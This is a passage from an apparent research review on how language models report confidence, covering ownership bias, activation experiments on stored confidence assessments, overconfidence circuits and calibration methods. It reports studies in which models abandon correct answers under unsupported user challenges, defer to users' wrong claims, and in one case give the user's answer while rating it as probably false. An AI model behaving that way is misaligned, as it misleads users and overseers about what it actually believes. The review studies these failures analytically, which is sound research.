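Three of the four models gave in less often when shown their earlier answer, and the effect was very large in Qwen3.5-4B. Llama gave in more often when shown its answer, but it also used a different conversation format, which might explain the reversal. The last column shows that Qwen3.5-4B gave in more often after a hidden answer than after no answer. As with GPT-4o's "xx", the placeholder notice itself may have had some effect, although the two versions also differed in wording and layout.

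The scripted participants had no stated accuracy, so we can't calculate how often the models should have given in. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models how often a source had been right before. The source always backed a wrong answer to a question the model could answer correctly. The models followed it more often as its stated accuracy rose, including when the source's claim came after the model had answered. So recent models use stated accuracy too, but without their initial confidence to compare against, we can't tell whether they give it too much weight.

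The differences between models were large. In a comparison that included both wrong suggestions and correct suggestions on questions the model had got wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus was much harder to mislead, but it also rejected many more correct suggestions.

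### When an earlier answer deserves trust

Sticking to an earlier answer can be sensible. A person who spent an hour on a problem last week may remember her conclusion but not her working, so she uses the conclusion in place of the evidence she no longer has. Kumaran and colleagues mention a similar theory of human confidence, in which people treat their own choices as a clue to the evidence behind them.

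That defence doesn't apply to Gemma's answers about latitude. Gemma gave a single letter with no working, so its earlier answer didn't represent any reasoning it had since lost. It may still have learned the habit of keeping its answers from text in which earlier answers do follow careful work. A forecaster that gets no advice can avoid switching back and forth at random by keeping its answer, but it has no reason to become more confident in it.

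The measure may also not reflect confidence once the model can see its earlier answer. It is based on the probability that the model will write the same letter again, and a model that tends to stay consistent could repeat a letter without being more confident that it is right. The researchers fitted the temperature of 3.3 to first answers, when no earlier answer was shown, so the rescaled numbers may not mean the same thing the second time. The test with another model's answer shows that the effect isn't just repetition of a letter, but it can't separate confidence in the answer from a tendency to stay consistent. Results for token probabilities may not carry over to stated confidence either. Kumaran later found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while token probabilities were not consistently better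 at predicting one than the other.

The invented advice also limits the conclusions. The researchers made the adviser disagree on every question, including the three in four that Gemma had got right, so an adviser described as 90% accurate was right only about a quarter of the time. The experiment can therefore test whether Gemma used the stated accuracy properly, but not whether following advice that is as accurate as stated would improve its answers. Gemma also had to pick one of the two latitudes and could not answer "unsure".

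In Ni's experiment, Qwen3.5-27B was less likely to accept correct advice when it could see its earlier reasoning. Given a note that named the right option without explaining it, the model corrected 80.2% of its initially wrong answers when its earlier reasoning was absent and 23.3% when it was present. Adding a correct explanation to the note raised these figures to 95.0% and 71.4%.

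## What a confidence report made after an answer reflects

In the latitude experiment, the researchers calculated Gemma's confidence from token probabilities instead of asking for it. Several experiments from 2026 test what stated confidence depends on. In some, researchers moved the answer or changed the model's activations while it processed the answer. In others, they compared the model's stated confidence with what it did next.

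### The same answer in the model's turn and in the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence in three ways and with each found ownership bias, meaning higher confidence in an answer presented as the model's own. One way was P(True), the measure Kadavath and colleagues used. The others asked for a percentage or for one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers between 0 and 1. The table gives averages for six open models on MMLU questions. The gap is how much higher confidence was when the answer was in the model's turn.

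| Request | Gap | ECE, model's turn | ECE, user's turn | Brier, model's turn | Brier, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.297 | 0.208 |
| Percentage | 0.181 | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.547 | 0.352 |
| Label | 0.268 | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.433 | 0.181 |

If the models had mainly deferred to users, they would have been more confident in the answers in the user's turn. But the experiment isn't a strong test of deference, because the user's turn presented a question "with answer" and didn't claim that the answer was right. The gap in confidence may also come partly from the wording, since the question was about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

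The models rated all four options, so three-quarters of the answers they rated were wrong, and well-calibrated ratings would have averaged 25%. Depending on the form of the request, average confidence was between 50% and 79% when the answer was in the model's turn and between 34% and 61% when it was in the user's turn. Both ranges were much too high, so lowering confidence was likely to help. Even in the user's turn, only the labels scored better than a constant forecast of 25%, which has a Brier score of 0.188.

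Inserting the options also makes ownership bias look less reasonable than it may be in normal use. The models' real choices were right 58% to 83% of the time, so an answer that a model chose is much more likely to be right than a random option. A model that treats the answer in its turn as its own choice is relying on a cue that the experiment made false. Whether moving a real answer helps depends on how overconfident the model is about its real choices. Suppose it gets 75% of them right and reports 80% confidence. If moving the answer lowers its confidence by 18 points, to 62%, the error grows from 5 points to 13.

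Moving the answer to the user's turn also helped on questions without listed options, where models rated one answer at a time. Average ECE was 0.06 to 0.18 lower there on school maths, common misconceptions and open-ended MMLU questions. GPT-5.2 also showed the bias on MMLU, with gaps of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22. The size of the bias varied widely between models, however. When models were asked for a percentage, the gap was 0.354 for Qwen3 30B and only 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B.

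Ownership bias isn't the main reason chat models are overconfident. When researchers measured confidence using the probabilities of the answer letters, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13 on average, and the chat layout added another 0.03.

A model can also favour its own answer when nothing marks the answer as its own. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) put different answers in the same place in a model's reply and had it write only the probability that each was right. On questions the model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. Ownership labels can't explain the difference, because both answers were in the same position. The model probably found its own wrong answer more plausible, which is also why it gave that answer in the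 first place.

The form of an answer affected confidence more than its correctness did. On trivia questions, the dataset's standard version of a correct answer got 11.4 points more confidence than another accepted version. Across all the questions, the standard correct answer got only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong one.

### An assessment that forms before the request

When asked how confident it is in an answer, a model might assess the answer then or retrieve an assessment it made earlier. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tests these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B.

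Gemma, a language model, processes each token through a stack of 62 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention can bring in information from earlier tokens, but never from later ones. The prompt contained a trivia question and the answer Gemma had given before, then a line break, then instructions to choose one of ten confidence levels. Because the line break comes before the instructions, its activations can't depend on them. If changing those activations changes the rating, some assessment of the answer must already have formed there.

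The researchers tested this by swapping activations between questions:

1. They ran Gemma on a question and answer that it had rated with low confidence, and saved its activations at the line break.
2. They ran it on another question and answer that it had rated with high confidence, but replaced the activations at the line break, in one layer, with the saved ones.
3. They let Gemma process the rest of the prompt and choose a confidence level.

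Gemma's confidence in the second answer fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. Any swap can disturb a model, so the researchers also swapped activations between questions for which Gemma had reported similar confidence. The shifts were larger when the ratings differed, and largest at layer 26. Swapping activations at the token just after the line break had no such effect.

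A related experiment measured how much information the line break carries. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other answers, which lowered Gemma's confidence to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations only at the line break. At layer 25, this recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none (−1.4%).

To trace how information from the answer reaches the rating, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens by setting its weight to zero. They did this with the long prompt that listed ten confidence levels and a short one that asked only for a digit from 0 to 9. The model produces its rating at the last token. The percentages are approximate.

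| Prompt | What the researchers blocked | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Last token reading the question and answer | 10% |
| Short | Last token reading the line break | 21% |
| Short | Line break reading the answer | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens reading the end of the answer | 50% |
| Long | The same, except that the line break could read it | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens reading any of the answer | 70% |
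| Long | The same, except that the line break could read it | 40% |

The 10% in the first row is no larger than the effect of blocking an irrelevant token, so confidence doesn't seem to be computed at the last token directly from the question and answer. Information instead passes from the answer to the line break, around layers 22 to 28, and then to the last token, around layers 30 to 36. In the long prompt, blocking the last token's attention to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between.

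The line break is an important part of the route, but not all of it. When it was the only later token that could attend to the end of the answer, a fifth of the ratings still changed. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, swaps at the line break also shifted confidence, but replacing the activations there with an average had no effect, probably because the reasoning trace also carried information about confidence.

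The stored assessment contained more than the probabilities of the words in the answer. Six summaries of those probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained another 38%.

The researchers conclude that the assessment forms automatically as a model answers. Their main experiment supports a narrower claim, because they took an answer Gemma had given earlier and pasted it into a new prompt. That prompt began by telling Gemma that it would see a question and its earlier answer, which may have been enough to start an assessment. The prompt also always described the answer as Gemma's own, so the experiment can't show whether ownership bias affects the stored assessment or enters later, when the model turns that assessment into a rating.

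### Confidence as readiness to commit

Confidence can affect whether a model answers a question. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models the option of declining multiple-choice questions. They pushed Gemma 3 27B's activations towards those it had when it was confident or unconfident. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. In all four models studied, stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after they accounted for token probabilities. But stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

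Kumaran followed this up by asking whether stated confidence says more about the truth of an answer or about what the model will do with it. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of a later decision. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it, in which case an imaginary user would see it, or to abstain by saying "I don't know". Kumaran used the same confidence ratings to predict both correctness and commitment, and compared the two predictions:

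gap = AUROC for commitment − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for commitment measures how well confidence separates answers the model kept from answers it withdrew. A positive gap means confidence predicts whether the model keeps an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

Kumaran tested four models without reasoning on two sets of multiple-choice questions. When the models chose from ten labelled confidence levels, the gap was positive in all eight combinations of model and question set, ranging from 0.05 to 0.26 with a median of 0.13. The gap for token probabilities ranged from −0.06 to 0.14, with a median of 0.02. Four reasoning models showed a similar pattern on four sets of questions, with a positive gap for stated confidence in 15 of 16 combinations and a median of 0.16. The pattern remained when Kumaran removed a warning about mistakes from the wording of the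 later choice.

A positive gap doesn't by itself show that stated confidence reflects anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half of its answers 90% confidence and half 60%, and commits only to those at 90%. Its confidence predicts commitment perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because some answers at 90% are wrong and many at 60% are right. The ratings are the true probabilities, yet the gap is 0.30 because the model decides whether to commit by applying a cutoff to its confidence.

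Kumaran used token probabilities as a stand-in for the evidence about correctness, predicted stated confidence from them with a regression, and kept the part the regression couldn't predict. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, Kumaran argues, this leftover part should be noise and predict neither commitment nor correctness. In the eight combinations without reasoning, it predicted commitment with a median AUROC of 0.64, but correctness with a median of 0.49, which is about chance. When Kumaran instead removed from token probabilities what they shared with stated confidence, the remainder predicted both commitment (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

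This argument works only if the noise affects the rating but not the decision. In the rival account, as Kumaran describes it, the model abstains when its stated confidence falls below a cutoff, so the noise affects both. For example, suppose every answer has a 70% chance of being right and the same token probability. The model randomly rates half of them 80% likely to be right and the other half 60%, and commits only to those it rates at 80%. The leftover part of its confidence then predicts commitment perfectly but doesn't predict correctness, even though every rating is a sincere, if inaccurate, estimate of correctness.

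The test therefore shows that stated confidence and later decisions share a factor that has little to do with whether the answer is right. That factor could be a readiness to commit, as Kumaran interprets it, or a mistaken belief about correctness that shapes both. In either case, a rating of 90% is a better guide for a user to whether the model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right.

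Activations suggest that much of this shared signal appears only after the model has answered. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations, taken either at the end of the question or just after the answer, to predict whether the answer was correct and what the later decision would be.

| Position of the activations | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for the later decision |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.53 | 0.68 |
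| Just after the answer | 0.66 | 0.94 |

These are the best results across layers. The request to commit or abstain came after both points. Answering added some information about correctness, but more about whether Gemma would commit or abstain.

Kumaran also tested whether these activations affect the decision to answer or abstain. Kumaran took a direction associated with low stated confidence and removed the part associated with token probabilities. Pushing Gemma 4's activations in the remaining direction made it abstain on more questions. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma already committed to about 85% of its answers. A belief that the answer is probably wrong could have the same effect as a reluctance to commit, so this experiment doesn't separate the two interpretations either.

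### Reading token probabilities under different prompts

The contrast between stated confidence and token probabilities also depends on how researchers measure the probabilities. Kim and Kang tested five open models on each of four question sets. They calculated each answer's probability while changing only the text before it, and kept the answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong the same.

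An answer often contains several tokens, so they combined the probabilities by taking the geometric mean:

token score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the answer's i-th token, given the text before it. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its score is √0.36, or 0.6. The score therefore doesn't fall just because an answer is long.

| Text before the answer | Average AUROC of the token score |
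|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:", all in the user's turn | 0.568 |
| The question in the user's turn, "Answer:" in the model's | 0.549 |
| The original request for an answer and its probability, then "Guess:" | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, so it looks much better than the token score in the first two rows and somewhat worse in the third. The models had produced their answers with the third prompt. Most of the change came from the instructions, and little came from the position of "Answer:". Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to put the token score slightly ahead of stated confidence.

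Moving from the first prompt to the third also raised the average token score from 0.149 to 0.732. The score was mostly below the models' accuracy under the first prompt, but above it in all 20 combinations under the third. A higher score can make ECE better or worse, depending on how many answers are right. On average, the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token scores changed by 0.287, almost as much as its typical size under the first prompt (0.304). In eight combinations, changing the prompt clearly reversed which measure was better calibrated.

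Kumaran's results may be less sensitive to this problem than these figures suggest. Kim and Kang's main tests used free-text answers, while all of Kumaran's tests on models without reasoning used listed options. When Kim and Kang's models chose a letter from listed options, changing the prompt moved the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average and never reversed it. The gap for stated confidence doesn't involve token probabilities. Only the finding that token probabilities have no such gap, and the test on what remains after removing them, depend on how Kumaran measured those probabilities.

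A difference in timing could matter more. Kumaran took the token probabilities when the model chose its answer, but collected the ratings after showing the model that answer. The model also decided whether to commit or abstain after seeing its answer. Stated confidence may therefore match the decision better partly because both are judgements of a visible answer. Measuring P(True) after the answer would help test this, because it is also a probability. If P(True) predicted commitment better than correctness, as stated confidence does, the difference would have more to do with timing than with whether the model puts its confidence into words.

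Kim and Kang's objection applies less to the finding that word probabilities explain only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. The researchers took those probabilities from the prompt that produced the answers, and that prompt included the confidence instructions. This setup resembles the third row of the table, where token scores best separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Circuits that inflate stated confidence

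Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that push its stated confidence too high. They worked mainly with two models of 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. When it was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced the answer in its turn with the correct one, left the rest of the conversation unchanged, and measured how its leaning towards high ratings changed:

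signal = average score of high ratings − average score of low ratings

A model converts these scores into next-token probabilities. The high ratings were six numbers from 70 to 99, and the low ratings were six from 0 to 30. The researchers then estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the change in this signal. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that produces a particular behaviour.

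Researchers found a circuit concentrated in the middle and later layers. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the signal on two sets of factual questions. Within each model, many of the same components ranked highly on all three sets of questions. The circuit differed from the one Qwen used to produce factual answers, and the two shared only about three of their ten most important components.

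Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the circuit responded to the truth of an answer. For instance, Qwen had said that Henry Feilden was an architect. The researchers tried the correct answer ("politician"), another correct wording ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Across many such questions, the signal fell by 8.5 with the correct answer, 8.2 with the other correct wording, 7.7 with the plausible wrong answer and 8.7 with the unrelated phrase. They conclude that a model is confident in the answer it gave, whether or not that answer is true.

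The choice of examples weakens this conclusion. The sample includes only cases in which inserting the correct answer sharply lowered confidence, and leaves out those in which it raised confidence. Because correct answers scored low by design, the sample can't show that the model generally treats true and false answers alike. It does show that ownership labels don't determine confidence on their own, because confidence fell even though every replacement was in the model's turn.

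Changing the activations of the ten most important components also reduced overconfidence. The change subtracted part of the average difference between activations for the original wrong answers and activations for the correct answers that had replaced them. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, this cut Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.020. It also produced large improvements in a bigger Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

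The lowest ECE didn't always come with the best Brier score. The adjustment that gave Llama an ECE of 0.020 left its Brier score at 0.161. A slightly weaker adjustment gave a worse ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. The stronger adjustment seems to have erased some of the differences in confidence between right and wrong answers.

Zhao and colleagues made these changes at the last token before the rating, where Gemma appeared to retrieve its stored assessment. If the inflation arises there, the stored assessment might be more accurate than the number the model writes. But the assessment could already be inflated before then, and neither study measured how much inflation was present at each stage.

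Platt scaling is a simpler option for anyone who only wants better-calibrated ratings. This two-constant formula, which Kaddour and colleagues applied to code reviews, needs no access to a model's activations. Zhao and colleagues fitted it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. In all four comparisons, it had a lower ECE than their best adjustment. For Qwen on questions taken from Google searches, the ECE was 0.016 with Platt scaling and 0.103 with the adjustment.

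## Confidence after a user challenges the answer in conversation

Platt scaling can correct a model's confidence in its first answers, but the correction may stop working once the user replies. A reply such as "are you sure?" can change the answer, the model's confidence, or both, even when the reply contains no new information.

### What a challenge should do to confidence

A user can ask whether the model is sure, claim that a different answer is right, or supply evidence. Bayes' rule covers all three:

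odds after = odds before × P(challenge | answer right) / P(challenge | answer wrong)

Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so 80% confidence means odds of 4. Suppose a user asks "are you sure?" after 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The question is three times as likely after a wrong answer, so the odds fall from 4 to 4/3, and confidence should fall to 57%. The original answer is still more likely right than wrong. If the user asks the same thing after every answer, confidence should stay at 80%.

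Experimenters usually challenge every answer, so their challenges don't indicate whether an answer is wrong. But a model with access to only one conversation can't detect this pattern. If real users mostly question wrong answers, some loss of confidence after a challenge is reasonable.

How much weight a contrary claim deserves depends on how often the person making it is right. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma gave an adviser's disagreement far more weight than the adviser's stated accuracy justified. Evidence is different because the model can assess its content, whoever supplies it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares an unsupported wrong claim, a reference note, and the same note phrased as the user's opinion. It separately counts how often the claim makes a model drop a right answer and how often the note makes it correct a wrong one. A model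 that ignored everything users said would never drop a right answer, but it would also never use the note to correct a wrong one.

A challenge can also lead a model to check its work. The check may produce new information even if the challenge contained none, and this can justify either more confidence or less.

### The FlipFlop experiment

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten models classification questions, challenged every answer, and recorded whether the model kept it. They called this the FlipFlop experiment. Across 67,640 conversations on seven tasks, models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The challenge "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?", which disagrees without giving a reason, lowered it by 22.9.

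All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But it was right 88% of the time at first, so it had many more right answers to lose. In every 100 conversations, it dropped about nine right answers and changed three or four wrong ones. Its accuracy would have fallen even if every change to a wrong answer had fixed it. When GPT-4 changed an answer, the original had been right about 72% of the time. (These figures are approximate, because the published rates are averages over tasks.)

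A model that changes few answers isn't necessarily good at knowing which ones to change. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) separates these abilities with a measure from signal detection theory. Applied to the FlipFlop results, it is

d′ = z(share of wrong answers changed) − z(share of right answers changed)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the model changes right and wrong answers equally often. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 79.7% of its wrong answers and 54.9% of its right ones, far more than GPT-4, but d′ is about 0.7 for both. GPT-4 was much firmer, but hardly better at telling which answers needed changing.

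### Newer models

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) challenged newer models' answers to 200 maths and reasoning questions in two ways. They made each challenge in a separate conversation, following the same first answer.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost, "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost, "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers fixed, "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers fixed, "You are wrong!" |
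|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 | 10 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 | 7 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 14 | 12 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its right answers to a mild question but far fewer to a flat contradiction. Claude did the reverse.

Saadat and Nemzer also asked for confidence in the first answer, in a third conversation that had no challenge. They conclude that Gemini was the best calibrated, but their score can't show this. A model gains x points for a right answer given with x% confidence and loses x points for a wrong one, so whenever it is more than 50% sure, it maximizes its expected score by claiming 100%. Gemini scored 13,795 in total and would have scored 13,800 by claiming 100% on every answer.

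Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They replayed each conversation without the challenge and subtracted the changes that still occurred. On moral questions, the models' ranking for giving in to a contrary opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking for giving in to a challenge that stated no opinion (average correlation −0.01).

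They also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, where changing the answer could be right or wrong. Without a challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical working in 15% of its second replies. Under four of the six polite challenges, this rose to between 70% and 91%, and most replies with working reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often changed its answer without showing any working, and it dropped right answers more readily than wrong ones when given a contrary opinion.

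The length of the reply matters too. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) trained a probe to predict which answers a model would correct, using only cases where its first answer was wrong. When replies were short, the probe also somewhat predicted which right answers the model would abandon (AUROC 0.57 to 0.69). This suggests a general tendency to switch answers. The result was different when models had 1,024 tokens for their reply.

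### Calibration turn by turn

In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure ECE separately at each turn of a conversation. ECE@2, for example, compares confidence and accuracy in the second reply. They asked three open models short factual questions, then sent messages such as "That doesn't sound right to me," picked at random from a list of eight. Each conversation ended when the model changed its answer or after five turns.

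Calibration got worse at the second turn. Across six ways of measuring confidence and three sets of questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.6 for Qwen2.5 7B and 2.9 for Gemma 2 9B.

One of the six measures was the token score, which Kim and Kang also used. In 23.7% of the conversations where it rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. This can happen because the score measures how predictable the words are at that point in the conversation. Suppose a model names Henry IV as the first king of the House of Lancaster, with a token score of 0.6. The user says, "I would say Henry V." If the model switches to that answer, it can copy the name from the message, perhaps with a score of 0.95. Copying can't explain every case, since only one of the eight messages named another answer. Having just written one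 short answer may also make the next one more predictable.

The researchers also calculated each reply's token score from the original question alone, without the rest of the conversation. The table compares this with the usual method. The first pair of columns is for TriviaQA, and the second pair appears to be as well.

| Model | Whole conversation, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Question only, turn 1 | Turn 2 |
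|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.264 | 0.076 | 0.081 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.241 | 0.334 | 0.236 | 0.247 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.102 | 0.155 | 0.092 | 0.103 |

Calibration hardly changed from the first reply to the second when answers were scored with only the question in the prompt. Much of the loss of calibration therefore seems to come from the conversation's effect on the token score. Scoring the new answer without the earlier conversation avoids most of this loss.

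Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, MTCal, is a small network that estimates confidence from the model's activations. They train it as follows:

1. At each turn, group the replies by token score.
2. Find the share of right answers in each group.
3. Train the network to output that share for every reply in the group, by minimizing the squared error.

If replies with token scores of 0.8 to 0.9 are right 70% of the time at turn 1 and 40% at turn 2, MTCal's network learns to output 0.7 at turn 1 and 0.4 at turn 2. After training on 800 questions from each set, its ECE at turn 2 was between 0.023 and 0.092 in all nine combinations of model and question set. But the training targets depend only on the token score and the turn, so they can't teach the network which replies are right among those with similar scores at the same turn. The paper doesn't report AUROC, so it's unclear how well MTCal separates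 right replies from wrong ones.

In one example, MTCal's confidence in "Henry IV" rose from 0.65 to 0.75 as the model repeated it through two challenges, then fell to 0.44 when the model switched to "Henry of Grosmont". A rise like this can be justified if the model changes wrong answers more readily than right ones, because the answers it keeps are then more likely to be right. The effect is small in the FlipFlop results, where GPT-4's answers were right about 88% of the time overall and about 91% of the time when it kept them.

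### Which part of the message moves the answer

*Not One Belief* separates what a user does, such as agreeing or objecting, from any answer the user states. The table shows how different second messages affected Qwen2.5-7B, which had answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly.

| Second message | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57% |
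| Agrees, then asks again | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Objects, names no answer | 12 | 71 | 30% |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

An objection alone made Qwen abandon 71 of its 119 right answers, because it prompted the model to change its answer without pointing it towards a better one. The paper's conclusion that the stated answer, not the objection, changes the model's answer is therefore true of repairs to wrong answers but not of these losses.

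Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, also found that naming an answer in an objection had a large effect, raising the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14 to 49 points. They then compared such objections made before the model had replied with those made afterwards. In three of five comparisons, models gave in more when they had already answered, so any tendency to stick to an earlier answer wasn't strong enough to prevent this.

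Qwen rarely corrected errors it had repeated when asked again, unless the user stated the right answer. Of the 81 questions it kept getting wrong, asking again up to the fifth turn fixed two, and starting a new chat fixed none. The new chat was a weak test because the model always picked its most probable next token, which made it likely to repeat its first answer. When the user offered the option of abstaining, Qwen took it on 94% of these questions and on 62% of those it had kept getting right, so abstaining was a rough sign of an error. Stating the right answer fixed 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording.

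The study then tried real evidence on four models. A keyword search picked one sentence from documents about each question, and the user passed it on as a retrieved note. The best-matching sentence that contained the answer fixed 67% to 76% of persistent errors. The best-matching sentence without the answer fixed 2% to 12%, or up to 16% under another scoring method. Sentences without the answer also reduced accuracy on questions the models had been getting right, from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

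Evidence helped when it contained the answer, but these results don't show that the models weighed it. Qwen also adopted many wrong answers that the user stated without evidence, so it may have copied a likely answer from the note. A sentence that includes the answer is also likely to be more relevant in other ways.

### The original answer and the revised one

When a model has changed its answer, "how confident are you?" could refer to the old answer or the new one. Post-challenge confidence, as defined at the start, is confidence in the old answer. Zhang and colleagues and *Not One Belief* instead score confidence in whatever answer the model gives at that turn.

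Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each. It gets 80 right and reports 90% confidence every time. After a challenge, it changes 30 answers, 20 of which had been right. It now has 70 right answers but still reports 90% confidence in each one it gives. For the 30 questions where it switched, its confidence in the original answer has therefore dropped from 90% to 10%.

| Confidence in | Scored against | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
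|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer, before the challenge | Original answer | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Current answer, after the challenge | Current answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Original answer, after the challenge | Original answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Current answer, after the challenge | Original answer (a mistake) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The challenge doubled the ECE, but a researcher who makes the mistake in the last row will conclude that it had no effect. The two correct ways of scoring give the same ECE and Brier score but different AUROCs. Confidence in the current answer is always 90%, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Confidence in the original answer separates them a little, because the model changed half of its wrong answers but only a quarter of its right ones.

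When a question has more than two options, a researcher can't work out a model's confidence in its old answer from its confidence in the new one, and has to ask about the old answer directly. Some models also drop an answer without giving another. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that counting these cases along with switches to a wrong answer could change which of two challenges looked more harmful.

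### Whether confidence predicts accuracy better after a challenge

*Not One Belief* gives the most direct comparison, using four measures of Qwen2.5-7B's confidence on the same 195 trivia questions. The user objected to the model's answer and stated a wrong one. The researcher trained the probe on first answers and did not change it afterward.

| Measure | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
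|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Token score | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The token score and the probe became worse guides to accuracy, stated confidence became a better one, and P(True) barely changed. Stated confidence was still far too low after the challenge, averaging 10% when 44% of answers were right.

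The measures diverged because they respond to different things. The token score often rises when the model repeats itself. The probe's output rose both when Qwen kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, so it seems to track the answer the model settles on. On questions left out of the probe's training, this pattern also held for Llama-3-8B but not for four other models. P(True) fell by 0.85 on average when Qwen switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so by that measure Qwen gave the user's answer while rating it as probably false.

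Token probabilities can suggest the opposite. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) studied pressure from other participants and found that models that switched to a wrong answer gave it an average probability of 0.92.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same Qwen model on the same dataset as *Not One Belief*, but only their token scores changed in the same direction. The ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.436 to 0.582, and the ECE of P(True) rose from 0.314 to 0.383. The starting level of confidence may explain the difference for stated confidence. In *Not One Belief*, stated confidence was too low on average before the challenge, so a fall in accuracy could bring confidence and accuracy closer together. If stated confidence was too high in Zhang and colleagues' version, the same fall would push them further apart.

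ECE rose in all nine of Zhang and colleagues' combinations of model and question set for the token score, and in eight each for stated confidence and P(True). So a challenge without evidence usually makes confidence in the current answer less well calibrated. There is less evidence on discrimination, and it is mixed. In debates between AI agents, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that stated confidence rose by 10.5 points when the answer was wrong and 5.5 when it was right, which narrowed the gap between confidence in right and wrong answers.

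An improved Brier score can also be misleading. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that user suggestions can lower the score by making accuracy more uniform. If following well-informed users raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 90%, even a constant forecast gets a better score.

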